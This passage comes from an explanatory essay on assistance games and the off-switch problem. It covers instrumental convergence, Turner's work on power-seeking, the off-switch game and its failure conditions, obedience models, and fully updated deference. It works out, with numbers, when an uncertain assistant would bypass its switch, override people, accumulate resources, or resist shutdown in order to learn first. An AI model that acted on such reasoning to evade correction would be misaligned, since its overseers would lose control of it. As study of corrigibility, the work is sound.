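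The assistant's calculation thus determines its level of autonomy, which can change during a single game. Early on, when its posterior is spread out, the assistant may keep consulting its user, like a level 3 system. Later, under the same policy, it may act at length without asking anything. In the paperclip game, the human makes two items and the assistant then makes up to a hundred with no further check.

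Designers can make an assistant less autonomous by changing the rules of the game. In the version of the doorman model where the assistant may only make suggestions, which the human can ignore without penalty, the assistant can affect the world only through the human. Its impact is therefore less direct, which makes it somewhat less agentic by Chan and colleagues' characteristics. This reduction comes from the limit on what the assistant may do, and the same limit would make a machine with a selfish objective less agentic too.

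A less autonomous system is not always much less risky. Feng and colleagues compare a level 5 system that can earn money unaided with a level 4 system that fails without help but succeeds once its user clicks "approve". They judge the two to be similarly risky. They also worry about users who stop paying attention and approve everything.

### Intelligence and the drive to dominate

The remaining argument for the claim is that a helper has no drive to dominate. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador defend this view in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), an opinion piece for Scientific American. They argue that people overestimate the danger of an accidental AI takeover because they conflate intelligence with the wish for dominance. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and say that it supplies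 the means but not the goal. Animals, they argue, have survival instincts because of natural selection, but AI systems have no such history, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

LeCun and Zador suggest that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and part of their evidence comes from zoology. Orangutans are among the most intelligent animals, but they live largely alone and the females do not seek dominance. Female Asian elephants cooperate closely without a clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance. LeCun and Zador take other risks seriously, including AI weapons and economic disruption. *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes a similar, earlier argument by the psychologist Steven Pinker that goals are separate from intelligence, so a clever machine would have no particular reason to depose its masters. Business Insider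 reports that LeCun later repeated the point to the Financial Times, saying that intelligence "has nothing to do with a desire to dominate".

Russell answered in an online exchange, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He agreed that nobody needs to build in a drive to dominate, but argued that the behaviour can arise without one. He returned to the coffee-fetching machine, adding a person who might switch it off on the way and a button that lets it switch off the person. If the coffee is its only source of reward, the optimal policy includes pressing the button. Staying in operation is an instrumental subgoal, one worth pursuing because it helps with almost any objective, and here it follows from the objective of fetching coffee.

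Suppose the coffee is worth 1 to the machine, the person switches the machine off with probability ε, and pressing the button brings an expected loss of c. The machine's expected reward is 1 − ε if it leaves the button alone and 1 − c if it presses, so it presses if c is less than ε. Russell says that it presses however small ε is, which is true if c is zero. Zador's objection is in effect that c is large, because people would retaliate or build other robots to protect themselves. Russell replied that this changes the problem he had set and does not affect his mathematical point.

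LeCun objected that the machine's reason to survive ends once it has delivered the coffee. He argued that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms, or without a way to add new terms when a problem shows up. He also argued that any machine remains physically vulnerable, and that a specialized second machine could defeat one that went wrong. Finally, he thinks instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than built-in objectives do.

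LeCun had said that only very foolish people would put the wrong objective into a system. Russell responded with an example that LeCun himself had supplied. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and later stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell asked why it had stopped. Facebook, a large and competent company, had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun could fairly answer that the company noticed and changed the objective.

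Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher in neural networks, thought the exchange came down to whether people can handle misaligned objectives, and suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success where Russell would not be. The alignment researcher Alexander Turner, writing as TurnTrout in *review of debate on instrumental convergence*, thinks the participants should have debated how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, given the world as it is and the objectives a machine might plausibly have. This seems right. Russell shows that a harmful subgoal *can* be optimal, while LeCun and Zador reply that in practice it usually won't be, which is a different claim that neither side did much to settle.

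That probability matters less to the question about helpers. Even if LeCun and Zador's premise is true, it gives no reason to think a helper is less agentic, because none of the definitions above includes a drive to dominate. A self-driving car has no such drive either. The premise also doesn't show that a helper lacks instrumental subgoals. Russell's machine is a helper in the everyday sense, since it fetches coffee for somebody else, and no assistant can help anyone while it is switched off.

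LeCun's remark that the danger ends once the coffee is delivered also applies less well to an assistant in the full sense. Unlike a machine with one errand, an assistant whose objective is a person's reward over a long horizon always has more to do, so it always has a reason to keep operating.

The two men disagree less than they seem to on another point. LeCun wants autonomous systems to have a trainable part in their objective, so that their handlers can teach them how to behave. In an assistance game, the posterior over θ is such a part. A machine that maximizes its *current* objective does worse by that objective if it lets anyone edit it, whereas an assistant treats a correction as information about what it was aiming at all along, so uncertainty can give it an incentive to accept being switched off.

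In the same exchange, Russell also argues that uncertain systems should be "minimally invasive" and avoid disturbing parts of the world whose value is unclear to them. This suggests that an assistant unsure of its goal would do less, but that depends on what is useful to do while it waits to find out.

### Waiting for the objective

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, study that wait in what they call a delayed-specification assistance game. At first, the assistant knows only a prior over possible reward functions. At a random time, the human tells it the true one, completely and in a single message. The assistant learns nothing more about the reward function before then, and afterwards it follows the best policy for the one it was told. The human has no other effect on the world.

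They compare the assistant to an Uber driver without a customer, who goes to a spot close to many likely customers, and to an empty restaurant, which prepares for a range of orders. In both cases, it makes sense to prepare for several goals before the actual one arrives.

They prove that the value of what the assistant does before the message has exactly two parts. If the message comes at step t, and the assistant passes through states s₀ to sₜ, the expected value is

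(1 − γ) · E[Σ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ · POWER(sₜ)],

where the sum runs from i = 0 to t. R̄ is the average of the possible reward functions, weighted by the prior, so the first part is the reward that the assistant can expect along the way. POWER is a measure of how well placed the assistant is. For each possible reward function, take the most that an assistant who knew it could earn from this state onwards, then average over the prior and rescale by the discount factor. The second part is therefore the value of still being able to do whatever the human turns out to want.

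For example, suppose an assistant is in a corridor between a tea room and a coffee room, and cannot leave either room once it enters. It assigns a 60 per cent probability to the human wanting tea and 40 per cent to coffee. It earns 1 for each step in the right room and nothing elsewhere, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so being in the right room from the start is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Entering the tea room now is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average. If the human will name the drink in four steps, waiting in the corridor is worth 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6, so the assistant should wait. If the human will take five steps, waiting is worth about 5.9, so the assistant should enter the tea room now.

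The corridor has the higher POWER because the assistant can still enter either room from there. That advantage shrinks as the expected wait for the message grows. In the limit where the message never comes, the assistant can do no better than maximize the average reward, which is true of any assistant that is uncertain and can't learn more.

If the message has the same chance p of arriving at every step, the problem becomes much easier to solve. Turner and colleagues prove that the assistant can then treat its situation as an ordinary Markov decision process, with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ and the reward

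R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · E[V*(s)],

where V*(s) is the most that the assistant could earn from state s if it knew the reward function, and the average is over the prior. The possibility of later correction acts like a bonus for being in states from which many objectives are achievable, and the bonus counts for more when correction is more likely.

That bonus can make a program cautious. Turner and colleagues used two small grid worlds to test an existing method called attainable utility preservation, or AUP, which penalizes a program for changing its ability to achieve other, randomly chosen goals. In Options, the program can reach its target faster by shoving a crate irreversibly into a corner, and in Damage, it has to avoid bumping into a person. Each run lasted 20 steps, and they scored the programs as if the true objective arrived at step 10.

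Over 1,000 random objectives, the AUP program beat one that only pursued its target in 78 per cent of cases in Options, but in only 49 per cent in Damage. Its average advantage was 15.59 in Options and 1.22 in Damage. Turner and colleagues say they do not know why the result in Damage was weaker. The experiment supports their way of scoring side effects, at least in worlds small enough to solve exactly. AUP is not the solution to the game, and they do not claim to have derived it as one.

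AUP penalizes a program for gaining abilities as well as for losing them, whereas the exact solution penalizes only losses. This difference matters for power-seeking. Turner and colleagues show that one can write the exact solution's reward as the average reward minus a penalty for being less able to achieve the possible objectives than under some baseline policy. The penalty becomes a bonus if the assistant is more able than under the baseline. The same term therefore rewards an assistant for leaving a vase unbroken and for collecting spare keys and a reserve of money, because both keep options open.

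*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) explicitly connects the delayed-specification game to Turner's theorems about machines that know their objective. The theorems show that, in a range of situations, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps options open and avoids deactivation. They cover a large collection of possible machines, each with its own objective. An assistant that does not know its objective averages over such a collection, so what is useful for most of the objectives is useful to the assistant. Uncertainty about what the human wants can therefore strengthen the assistant's reason to acquire general-purpose means, while weakening its reason to commit to any one goal.

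This does not prove that assistants seek power over people, because the human in the game has no resources for the assistant to take and cannot be pushed aside. The average reward is also lower in states that the human would probably dislike, so a prior that gives enough weight to people's wish to stay in charge could outweigh the value of extra keys and money. Turner and colleagues say that this prior is itself hard to specify.

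The assistant also cannot hurry, delay or prevent the human's message, so the game leaves out the case that worries Russell most. Turner and colleagues say that it may be unwise to let an assistant maximize its own POWER in a world it shares with people, because it might stop them from correcting it, or move so far away that they can no longer reach it.

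## Why an uncertain assistant lets itself be stopped

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proves that an assistant able to disable its own off-switch has a reason to leave the switch alone, provided that it is unsure what the human wants and the human uses the switch sensibly. This result is the strongest argument that assistance lowers risk, because people who can switch a machine off can limit the harm from most of its other faults. Russell calls the off-switch problem the core of the problem of controlling intelligent systems.

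### The off-switch game

The game has one round. The assistant has an action in mind that would be worth U to the human, and U may be negative. The human knows U, while the assistant has only a probability distribution over it. The assistant moves first and can do one of three things:

- act immediately, which earns U;
- switch itself off, which earns 0;
- defer, which means proposing the action and waiting. The human then either lets the action go ahead, which earns U, or switches the assistant off, which earns 0.

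Acting immediately includes any way of bypassing the human, such as disabling the switch. Both players receive the same payoff, so this is a very small assistance game in which U corresponds to θ.

A rational human lets the action go ahead if U is positive and switches the assistant off if U is negative. Deferring therefore earns the larger of U and 0, written max(U, 0). This is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average cannot be less than the average of U or less than 0:

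E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the expected payoff from deferring, and the right side is the best the assistant can do without asking. Deferring is strictly better whenever the assistant thinks U could be either positive or negative.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) works through an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*. An assistant can book Alice into an expensive hotel. It thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and 60 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth the mean, 10. If the assistant asks first, Alice has a 60 per cent chance of approving, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 comes from avoiding the bookings she would regret, which make up 40 per cent of cases and would be worth −20 to her on average.

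The argument still works if the assistant is confident. Suppose it thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90, with all values equally likely, so it is 90 per cent sure Alice would like the hotel. Booking at once is then worth 40, and asking her first is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. The assistant should still ask, though it now gains only 0.5 by doing so.

A machine that is certain of its objective gains nothing by asking a human before it acts. If it is certain that the booking is worth exactly 10, Alice's answer cannot improve its decision, and each percentage point of risk that she wrongly refuses lowers the expected value of asking by 0.1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is optimal for such a machine only if the human is perfectly rational, and even then it does no better than the machine's best choice without asking.

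An uncertain assistant has reason to defer only if the human's decision depends on U. If the shutdowns came from lightning cutting the power, they would be unrelated to whether the action was good, and waiting for the next storm would never be better than immediately choosing the better of acting and switching off. The assistant defers to a human because the human presses the switch more often when the action is bad. In 2015, Soares and colleagues tried to make a machine accept shutdown by adjusting its utility function, which scores outcomes. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best that approach achieved was a machine indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In the off-switch game, the assistant prefers to keep the switch working.

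The proof resembles a theorem about the value of information that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. Suppose somebody must choose among several options and can first learn something for free. They can still pick the option they would have picked anyway, or switch if the new information favours another, so their expected payoff cannot fall. In the off-switch game, the free information is whether U is positive or negative.

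### What the proof assumes

The theorem needs several conditions besides an uncertain assistant:

- the human judges correctly whether the action is good;
- the assistant receives that judgement without distortion;
- the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows;
- asking costs nothing;
- the assistant has no other way to learn about U;
- the assistant maximizes expected payoff and updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

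As in every assistance game, the assistant must also already aim to maximize the human's payoff. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that building such an assistant is a difficult open problem.

In the first hotel case, the assistant asks the user as long as the loss from delay and bother is less than 8. In the second, the loss must be less than 0.5, so a loss of 1 is enough to make the more confident assistant book without asking. Some decisions, such as stock trades made within milliseconds, also leave no time for a question.

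Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that other sources of information are a problem for this argument. If Alice's old bookings show what she thinks of expensive hotels, the assistant may do best to disable the switch, read them, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on where the assistant can get its information as well as on how accurate its uncertainty is. This limit is serious because an assistant that can read a person's email and purchase history has many sources besides the person's answer.

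### Human error

People make mistakes, and sometimes an assistant should not let them decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has fairly good information about what it should do, and the toddler could hardly understand a problem with its driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off-switch.

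To analyse such cases, they assume that the human is more likely to make a mistake when little is at stake. The probability that the human lets the action go ahead is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)).

Here a larger β means more mistakes, the reverse of its meaning in the cooking game. If the assistant's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then the gain from deferring over the best alternative is

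Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

The slope π′(U) is how quickly the human's probability of approving rises as the action gets better. C is the event that the human overrules the assistant's best guess. The first term is the benefit of consulting a human whose answers depend on U, and it grows with the assistant's uncertainty. The second term is the loss the assistant would expect if those overrulings were random. The car has a small σ² and the toddler has a large β, so the first term is tiny and the car should keep driving. If μ is zero, the second term disappears and the assistant always does best to defer, even to an erratic human.

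Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop both the normal distribution and the particular error curve, since neither is realistic in general. They show that five numbers settle the assistant's choice for any belief about U and any pattern of human error. These are the probability p₊ that U is positive, the average values e₊ and e₋ of U when it is positive and negative, and the probabilities r₊ and r₋ that the human decides correctly in each case. With p₋ = 1 − p₊, deferring is worth

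p₊ · r₊ · e₊ + p₋ · (1 − r₋) · e₋.

(The paper's theorem has r₋ where it should have 1 − r₋, but the proof has the correct form.) The first term covers good actions that the human approves, and the second covers bad actions that the human approves by mistake.

Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability q, whether or not she would like the hotel. In the first hotel case, deferring is then worth 18(1 − q) − 8q. This is more than 10, the value of booking at once, as long as q is below 8/26, or about 31 per cent, so the assistant should ask Alice even if she is quite unreliable. In the second case, deferring is worth 40.5(1 − q) − 0.5q, which is more than 40 only if q is below 0.5/41, or about 1.2 per cent.

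| Assistant's belief about U | Book at once | Defer to a human who never errs | Error rate above which booking at once is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | about 31 per cent |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | about 1.2 per cent |

The more confident the assistant is that an action is good, the less often the human has to be wrong before the assistant does better by acting alone. This is reasonable if the confidence is justified, but a wrongly confident assistant makes the same calculation, and it is the one that most needs correcting. An assistant will also override an ordinary adult, as the car overrides the toddler, if it models that adult's judgement as poor enough.

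### Misleading answers

Neth uses the second hotel case to argue that deference is never guaranteed. Even if Alice knows what she wants, the assistant may not learn it from her. It might mishear her on a bad line, or she might lie or deceive herself about what she likes. An assistant that understands people must assign some probability to these possibilities, and if it puts the chance of a misleading answer above 1.2 per cent, it books without asking. Neth can construct a similar case for any error rate above zero by making the assistant confident enough.

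Making the assistant ignore the possibility that people send misleading signals would not help. Neth argues that such an assistant would do badly at many real tasks, such as playing the negotiation game Diplomacy, and people would probably not deploy it for important work.

This seems to conflict with Good's theorem, since Alice's answer is free and still carries some information. Neth explains this by distinguishing deferring from learning. Someone who learns Alice's answer can still do anything they could have done before, including booking the hotel after she says no. An assistant that defers gives up that option, because her answer decides whether the hotel is booked.

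With an error rate of 2 per cent, for instance, the booking still has an expected value of about 2.8 after Alice refuses it. The assistant was so confident she would like the hotel that it thinks her refusal is fairly likely to be a mistake. If it can decide after hearing her answer, it will book the hotel either way, for an expected value of 40. If it has to follow her answer, it expects only about 39.7. So it is willing to listen to Alice but not to let her decide, and she has a working off-switch only if it lets her decide.

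The 1.2 per cent threshold depends on Neth's assumption that misleading answers are equally common whatever the stakes. The threshold is much higher if people mostly err about things that hardly matter to them, as in the error curve of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. With that curve and β = 1, Alice errs in about 1.4 per cent of cases, but deferring is still worth about 40.48 because nearly all her errors concern hotels to which she is almost indifferent. Booking at once becomes the better choice only when she errs in nearly 8 per cent of cases. Neth's assumption is a better fit for errors caused by a bad phone line than for those caused by ordinary indecision, which are closer to the curve.

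Neth also questions whether an advanced assistant would value information as Good's theorem requires. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and people might want an assistant that shares their caution. Such an agent sometimes prefers to avoid free information because it might be misleading. Good's theorem also requires an agent to be certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and any physical machine can malfunction, so a sensible machine would allow for some chance of failure. In earlier work, Neth showed that it can sometimes be rational for such a machine to refuse free information.

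Neth concludes that anyone who wants a proof of safety must choose between strong assumptions, which yield interesting guarantees but may not hold for real machines, and weak assumptions, which apply to more machines but prove little. The off-switch game was appealing partly because designers would not have to write down exactly what people want, since the assistant would defer anyway. But if deference depends on the assistant's prior, designers have to get the prior right, which is presumably just as hard.

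Neth argues that it isn't enough for an assistant to defer almost always, because a single failure might be irreversible. In an example he borrows from Russell, a confident assistant carries out a plan to stop climate change without asking, though the plan would permanently turn the sky orange. He also sees no good reason to think failures would be rare.

His argument refutes the claim of a guarantee. We can infer less from it about how common failures would be, since that depends on how confident assistants are and how people make mistakes. The assistant has a wide margin in the first hotel case. The orange sky case also favours deference more than the hotel case does if the assistant's prior gives real weight to people hating the result, because asking is more valuable when the possible loss is very large.

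### Private information

In the original game, the human knows everything that matters. This assumption is least likely to hold for the machines that worry people most, which may work faster and have more data than their supervisors. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2025) lets the human and the assistant each see only part of the situation. It finds that an assistant may then do best to bypass even a perfectly rational human.

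Their example is about deleting files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The assistant writes code that is equally likely to suit the old version ("legacy") or the new one ("modern"), and only the assistant knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it earns 0:

| | Legacy code | Modern code |
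|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human has to decide without knowing which code it wrote. On version 1.0, the average payoff from running the code is −1, so the human refuses. On version 2.0, it is +2, so the human agrees. The overall expected payoff is 1.

The pair can do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking, which earns 1 on average, and asks only about modern code. When asked, the human again agrees on version 2.0 and refuses on version 1.0, which earns 2.5 on average. The expected payoff rises to 1.75, the most any pair of policies can earn. The assistant bypasses the human on legacy code because it can see that this code can do little harm. The human can't see the code, so if asked, they would refuse on version 1.0 and lose the +3.

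In this example, the assistant can solve the problem by telling the human which code it has written. The human can then run the code only where it helps, for an expected payoff of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that some optimal pair of policies has the assistant always defer if it can communicate everything it has observed, or if it knows nothing relevant that the human does not. If the human can communicate everything to the assistant, however, some optimal pair has the assistant never defer.

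Partly closing the information gap between the human and the assistant can make the assistant defer less. A second version of the example has three equally likely operating systems, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, and two types of code. When the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant's best policy is always to ask, and the expected payoff is 1. When the human sees the whole number, the best policy is to ask about only one of the two types and run the other straight away, which raises the expected payoff to 4/3 but gives the human fewer chances to use the off-switch. Garber and colleagues prove that giving the assistant less information, or a larger but still limited set of messages to send, can also make it defer less.

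Garber and colleagues argue that policies that avoid shutdown could be bad even when they maximize the human's own payoff, because the payoff function may not express everything that people care about. They leave open whether examples like these are common in practice. Still, the result shows that an assistant can have a reason to bypass the off-switch without being hostile or doubting the human's judgement.

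### When an assistant should disobey

A human who supervises an assistant usually gives it orders as well as using an off-switch. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) ask when the assistant should follow those orders. A self-driving car should let its owner take over if the car is going too fast in snow, but it should not let a child switch it to manual by accident.

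In one model, the human orders an action at each step, and the assistant uses the orders as evidence about θ, which represents what the human wants, before acting. The assistant's obedience is the probability that it follows an order. Its autonomy advantage is the extra reward it expects to earn compared with following every order. An assistant that always obeys therefore has an advantage of zero and can never do better than the human's own decisions.

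Milli and colleagues prove that the optimal assistant obeys every order if and only if the human is rational. If the human sometimes gives poor orders, the optimal assistant does better by sometimes disobeying. It learns from many orders what the human is trying to achieve, and can then recognize an order that doesn't fit that goal. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best. An erratic human eventually gains the most from such an assistant, but the gain takes longer to arrive because erratic orders are poor evidence of what the human wants.

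All this depends on the assistant having a correct model. In the simulations, the human's reward depends on ten features of each action, and Milli and colleagues gave some assistants too few features and others too many. Assistants with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and in some cases earned less than one that simply followed orders. Suppose a driving assistant's model includes speed but not car sickness. If a passenger who usually likes to arrive early orders it to take a slow, straight road, the assistant can explain the order only as a mistake, so it takes a fast, winding road instead.

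Irrelevant features in the assistant's model did much less harm than missing ones. They give the assistant more ways to make sense of an order, so it obeys more often than it would with the true model. It still earned more reward than a blindly obedient assistant. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of too many features.

They also found an advantage in a simpler method of inference. The optimal assistant acts on the mean of its posterior. The simpler one ignores the prior and acts on the maximum likelihood estimate, the θ that makes the observed orders most probable. If the human makes random errors of the kind in the model, being wrong about how error-prone the human is doesn't change how the simpler assistant acts, but it can change how the optimal one acts. The simpler assistant is also at least as likely to follow the human's first order as any other assistant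 that infers θ and acts on its estimate. It should follow that order whenever some possible objective would make the order the best one.

Milli and colleagues use this property to detect a bad model. The assistant obeys the first ten orders even when it disagrees, and checks whether it would have followed each one if it had seen no others. If it often would not have, its model probably lacks something the human cares about, so it keeps obeying. Otherwise, it starts to act on its own estimate. In the simulations, this did better than the plain method when the model was missing features, and equally well when it was not.

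The test can only catch errors that show up in the orders, and it relies on a simple theory of human error that the researchers admit is not literally true. They conclude that assistants should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

### Making the assistant more uncertain

Designers can make an assistant more deferential by making it more uncertain, but this can also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a variant of their game in which the assistant gets a noisy indication of what a new customer wants. If designers have the assistant treat this indication as less reliable than it is, it has a stronger incentive to wait for the customer's decision but becomes worse at picking something worth proposing. The expected payoff was highest when the assistant was as uncertain as the evidence justified. Extra doubt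 reduced the payoff more steeply when the assistant had four or eight possible actions than when it had one.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects more broadly that technical solutions to shutdown impose a high "safety tax" on performance. He thinks researchers should first establish how far machines would resist shutdown when they were about to cause a catastrophe, since that determines whether the loss of performance is justified. In the off-switch game, this loss occurs only when the assistant is more uncertain than its evidence justifies. An assistant with accurate uncertainty loses no performance, but it also defers only as much as its evidence justifies.

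### Deference as a result of planning

The assistant in the hotel example asks Alice because asking has an expected payoff of 18, compared with 10 for acting without asking. Russell's coffee-fetching machine makes the same kind of comparison when deciding whether to disable the person who might switch it off, but reaches the opposite answer. Both choose the option with the highest expected payoff, so the assistant's deference does not come from reduced agency.

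The causal test by Kenton and colleagues gives the same result. Suppose somebody rewired the system so that Alice's approval switched the assistant off and her refusal let it book. If the assistant learned of the change before choosing its policy, it would no longer defer to her, because waiting would now get her the hotels she dislikes. It originally deferred because of what deferring would achieve, which makes its behaviour agentic under this definition.

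A person who relies on this kind of deference is relying on the assistant to calculate correctly. Designers can obtain deference in other ways. The assistant that Milli and colleagues designed follows a fixed rule to obey its first ten orders, whatever it calculates. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives an assistant a small set of specified utilities to make it accept shutdown. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), that approach does not require uncertainty about what people want. An assistant that defers only because it is uncertain has no such rule. If the assistant that asked Alice about the hotel became 90 per cent sure that she would like it, and thought her answers were misleading 2 per cent of the time, the same planning would lead it to book without asking.

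## What happens to deference once the assistant has learned what it can

An assistant that defers only because it is unsure what the human wants has less reason to defer as it learns more. Once it has learned all it expects to, it gains nothing by leaving a decision to the human. This is called the problem of fully updated deference. Critics of assistance games add that an assistant can predict this, and so may resist being switched off long before it has learned that much.

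### How the gain from deferring shrinks

Take the off-switch game with a human who never errs and an assistant that would otherwise act at once. Deferring makes a difference only when the action is bad. The human then stops an action worth U, a negative number, and so saves −U. The gain from deferring is therefore the average loss that it avoids:

Δ = E[max(−U, 0)].

Suppose the assistant's belief about U is normal, with a positive mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Let φ be the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. Writing U as μ + σz and integrating over all z below −μ/σ gives

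Δ = σ · φ(μ/σ) − μ · Φ(−μ/σ),

where Φ(−μ/σ) is the probability that the action is bad. The formula that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived for a human who makes mistakes gives the same result as the mistakes disappear. The probability of approval then jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0, so its average slope is the density of the belief at zero, φ(μ/σ)/σ, and the human overrules the assistant exactly when the action is bad.

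With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the gain is 0.2420 − 0.1587, or about 0.083. The table shows what happens as the belief narrows around the same mean. Its last column assumes, as Neth does in the hotel case, that human errors are equally common whatever the stakes.

| Standard deviation of the belief | Probability that the action is bad | Gain from deferring | Human error rate above which acting alone is better |
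|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 per cent | 0.396 | 22 per cent |
| 1 | 16 per cent | 0.083 | 7 per cent |
| 0.5 | 2.3 per cent | 0.0042 | 0.4 per cent |
| 0.25 | 0.003 per cent | 0.000002 | 0.0002 per cent |

Halving the standard deviation from 1 to 0.5 divides the gain by about 20, and halving it again divides what remains by more than 2,000. These reductions take little data. If the assistant starts with a standard deviation of 1 and each observation of the human is a reading of U with independent noise that also has a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation after n observations is 1/√(1 + n). It reaches 0.5 after three observations and 0.25 after fifteen.

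The gain from asking never reaches zero, so the off-switch theorem still holds, but a small penalty for asking is enough to outweigh it. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per question and the readings leave the mean at 1. The assistant stops asking once its standard deviation falls below about 0.58, which happens after two observations, when it still assigns a 4 per cent chance to the action being bad. Reducing the penalty to 0.001 lowers the threshold to about 0.41, and the assistant still stops asking after five observations.

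Higher stakes, by contrast, favor asking. If the action matters 10,000 times as much and the penalty for asking stays at 0.01, an assistant in the last row of the table asks, because it gains about 0.018 by asking. However, an assistant with the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.125 would not ask even if the stakes were a trillion times higher. Normal distributions have very thin tails, and an assistant whose belief gave more weight to disasters would keep asking for longer.

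### Settling on the right value or the wrong one

None of this is a fault if the assistant's belief is accurate. In the last row of the table, only about one action in 30,000 is bad, and the bad ones are only slightly bad. Asking about every action would reduce the human's payoff by about 300 units for each bad action prevented, while the bad action itself would have reduced it by about 0.06. Given that difference, a person with a good assistant would want it to stop asking.

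Now suppose the action is really worth −5 and the assistant has misinterpreted what it observed. Its calculation is the same, so it acts without asking and the human loses 5. The chance to press the switch was worth 5 to the human, but the assistant valued it at 0.000002. If the assistant keeps misinterpreting the human in the same way, more observations will only narrow its belief around the wrong value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an assistant overconfident about the value of its actions will be hard to correct.

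### The option of learning first

So far, the assistant could only act, defer or switch itself off. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives it more options and argues that one of them defeats the case for deference.

The assistant in the article starts with three candidate objectives, each with a probability of one third, and no single outcome is nearly best for all three. It also believes that people's behaviour follows the true objective closely enough that they would achieve it fairly well without help. It starts to pursue the first candidate, then sees its programmers heading for the off-switch and concludes that this candidate is wrong. The other two now have a probability of one half each.

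The assistant could carry on regardless, pick one of the other two objectives, aim for the best average of the two, or shut down and leave the work to people. It does best to shut down if

½U₂(m) + ½U₃(m) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃),

where m is the outcome of aiming for the average, and v₂ and v₃ are what people would achieve if U₂ or U₃ were the true objective. Suppose the assistant would score 100 by pursuing the right objective, 0 by pursuing the wrong one, and 50 by compromising. If people would score 70 without it, it prefers to be shut down, even though it is much better than they are at pursuing any given objective.

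This does not work for every pair of objectives. Arbital points out that if the only possible objectives were paperclips and staples, a universe half full of each would probably beat anything people would do. But a realistic assistant would have a very wide range of candidate objectives, which would make a compromise worse and people's knowledge more valuable.

The argument so far favours Russell's approach. Arbital then adds the option of avoiding shutdown, gathering as much evidence as possible about the true objective, and pursuing whatever it turns out to be. If the learning lowers the score by 5 points, this option scores 95, against 70 for shutting down. People's only advantage was knowing which objective was right, and the assistant can learn that by watching them. It can work this out in advance, so it has a reason to resist shutdown while it is still uncertain.

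An assistant that believes it cannot learn which objective is true has no reason to defer, so giving it that belief would not block this option. It has a reason to defer only if it thinks people's behaviour depends on the true objective, and in that case it can learn from their behaviour. If it thinks their behaviour is unrelated to the objective, it maximizes the average over its remaining candidate objectives, as any assistant does when it can't learn more.

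The prior and the available evidence therefore fix one final objective, even if nobody knows at the start what it will be. Arbital argues that a sufficiently intelligent assistant will accept or resist shutdown just as a machine with that final objective would. The assistant would also resist changes to its prior, since a new prior would lead to a different final objective. Designers want an off-switch because they don't know how to write a prior that reliably leads to what people want. If they did, they could switch the assistant on and let it learn.

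This equivalence holds for shutdown but not for everything else the assistant does. A machine that starts with the final objective acts on it immediately, while an uncertain assistant still has reason to ask questions and avoid irreversible steps. The argument also assumes that the assistant can prevent its own shutdown and can keep learning from people after defying them. Both assumptions are more plausible for a very capable assistant, the kind Arbital's claim is about, than for a weak one.

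Arbital suggests that a solution would need an assistant that expects its own final conclusion to be wrong and treats people's attempt to shut it down as evidence of this. But an assistant that sees people approaching the switch will update on that too, and then trust the updated belief. The article compares this with the Death in Damascus puzzle. Death, who predicts people's choices very well, tells a man that whether he stays in Damascus or flees to Aleppo, he will have chosen the wrong city and will die. Some nonstandard decision theories can represent such a situation, but nobody has turned them into a design for an assistant.

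### A sign error

An assistant can lose its reason to obey a shutdown order before it has learned anything. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with an assistant whose programmers made a mistake in the reward function.

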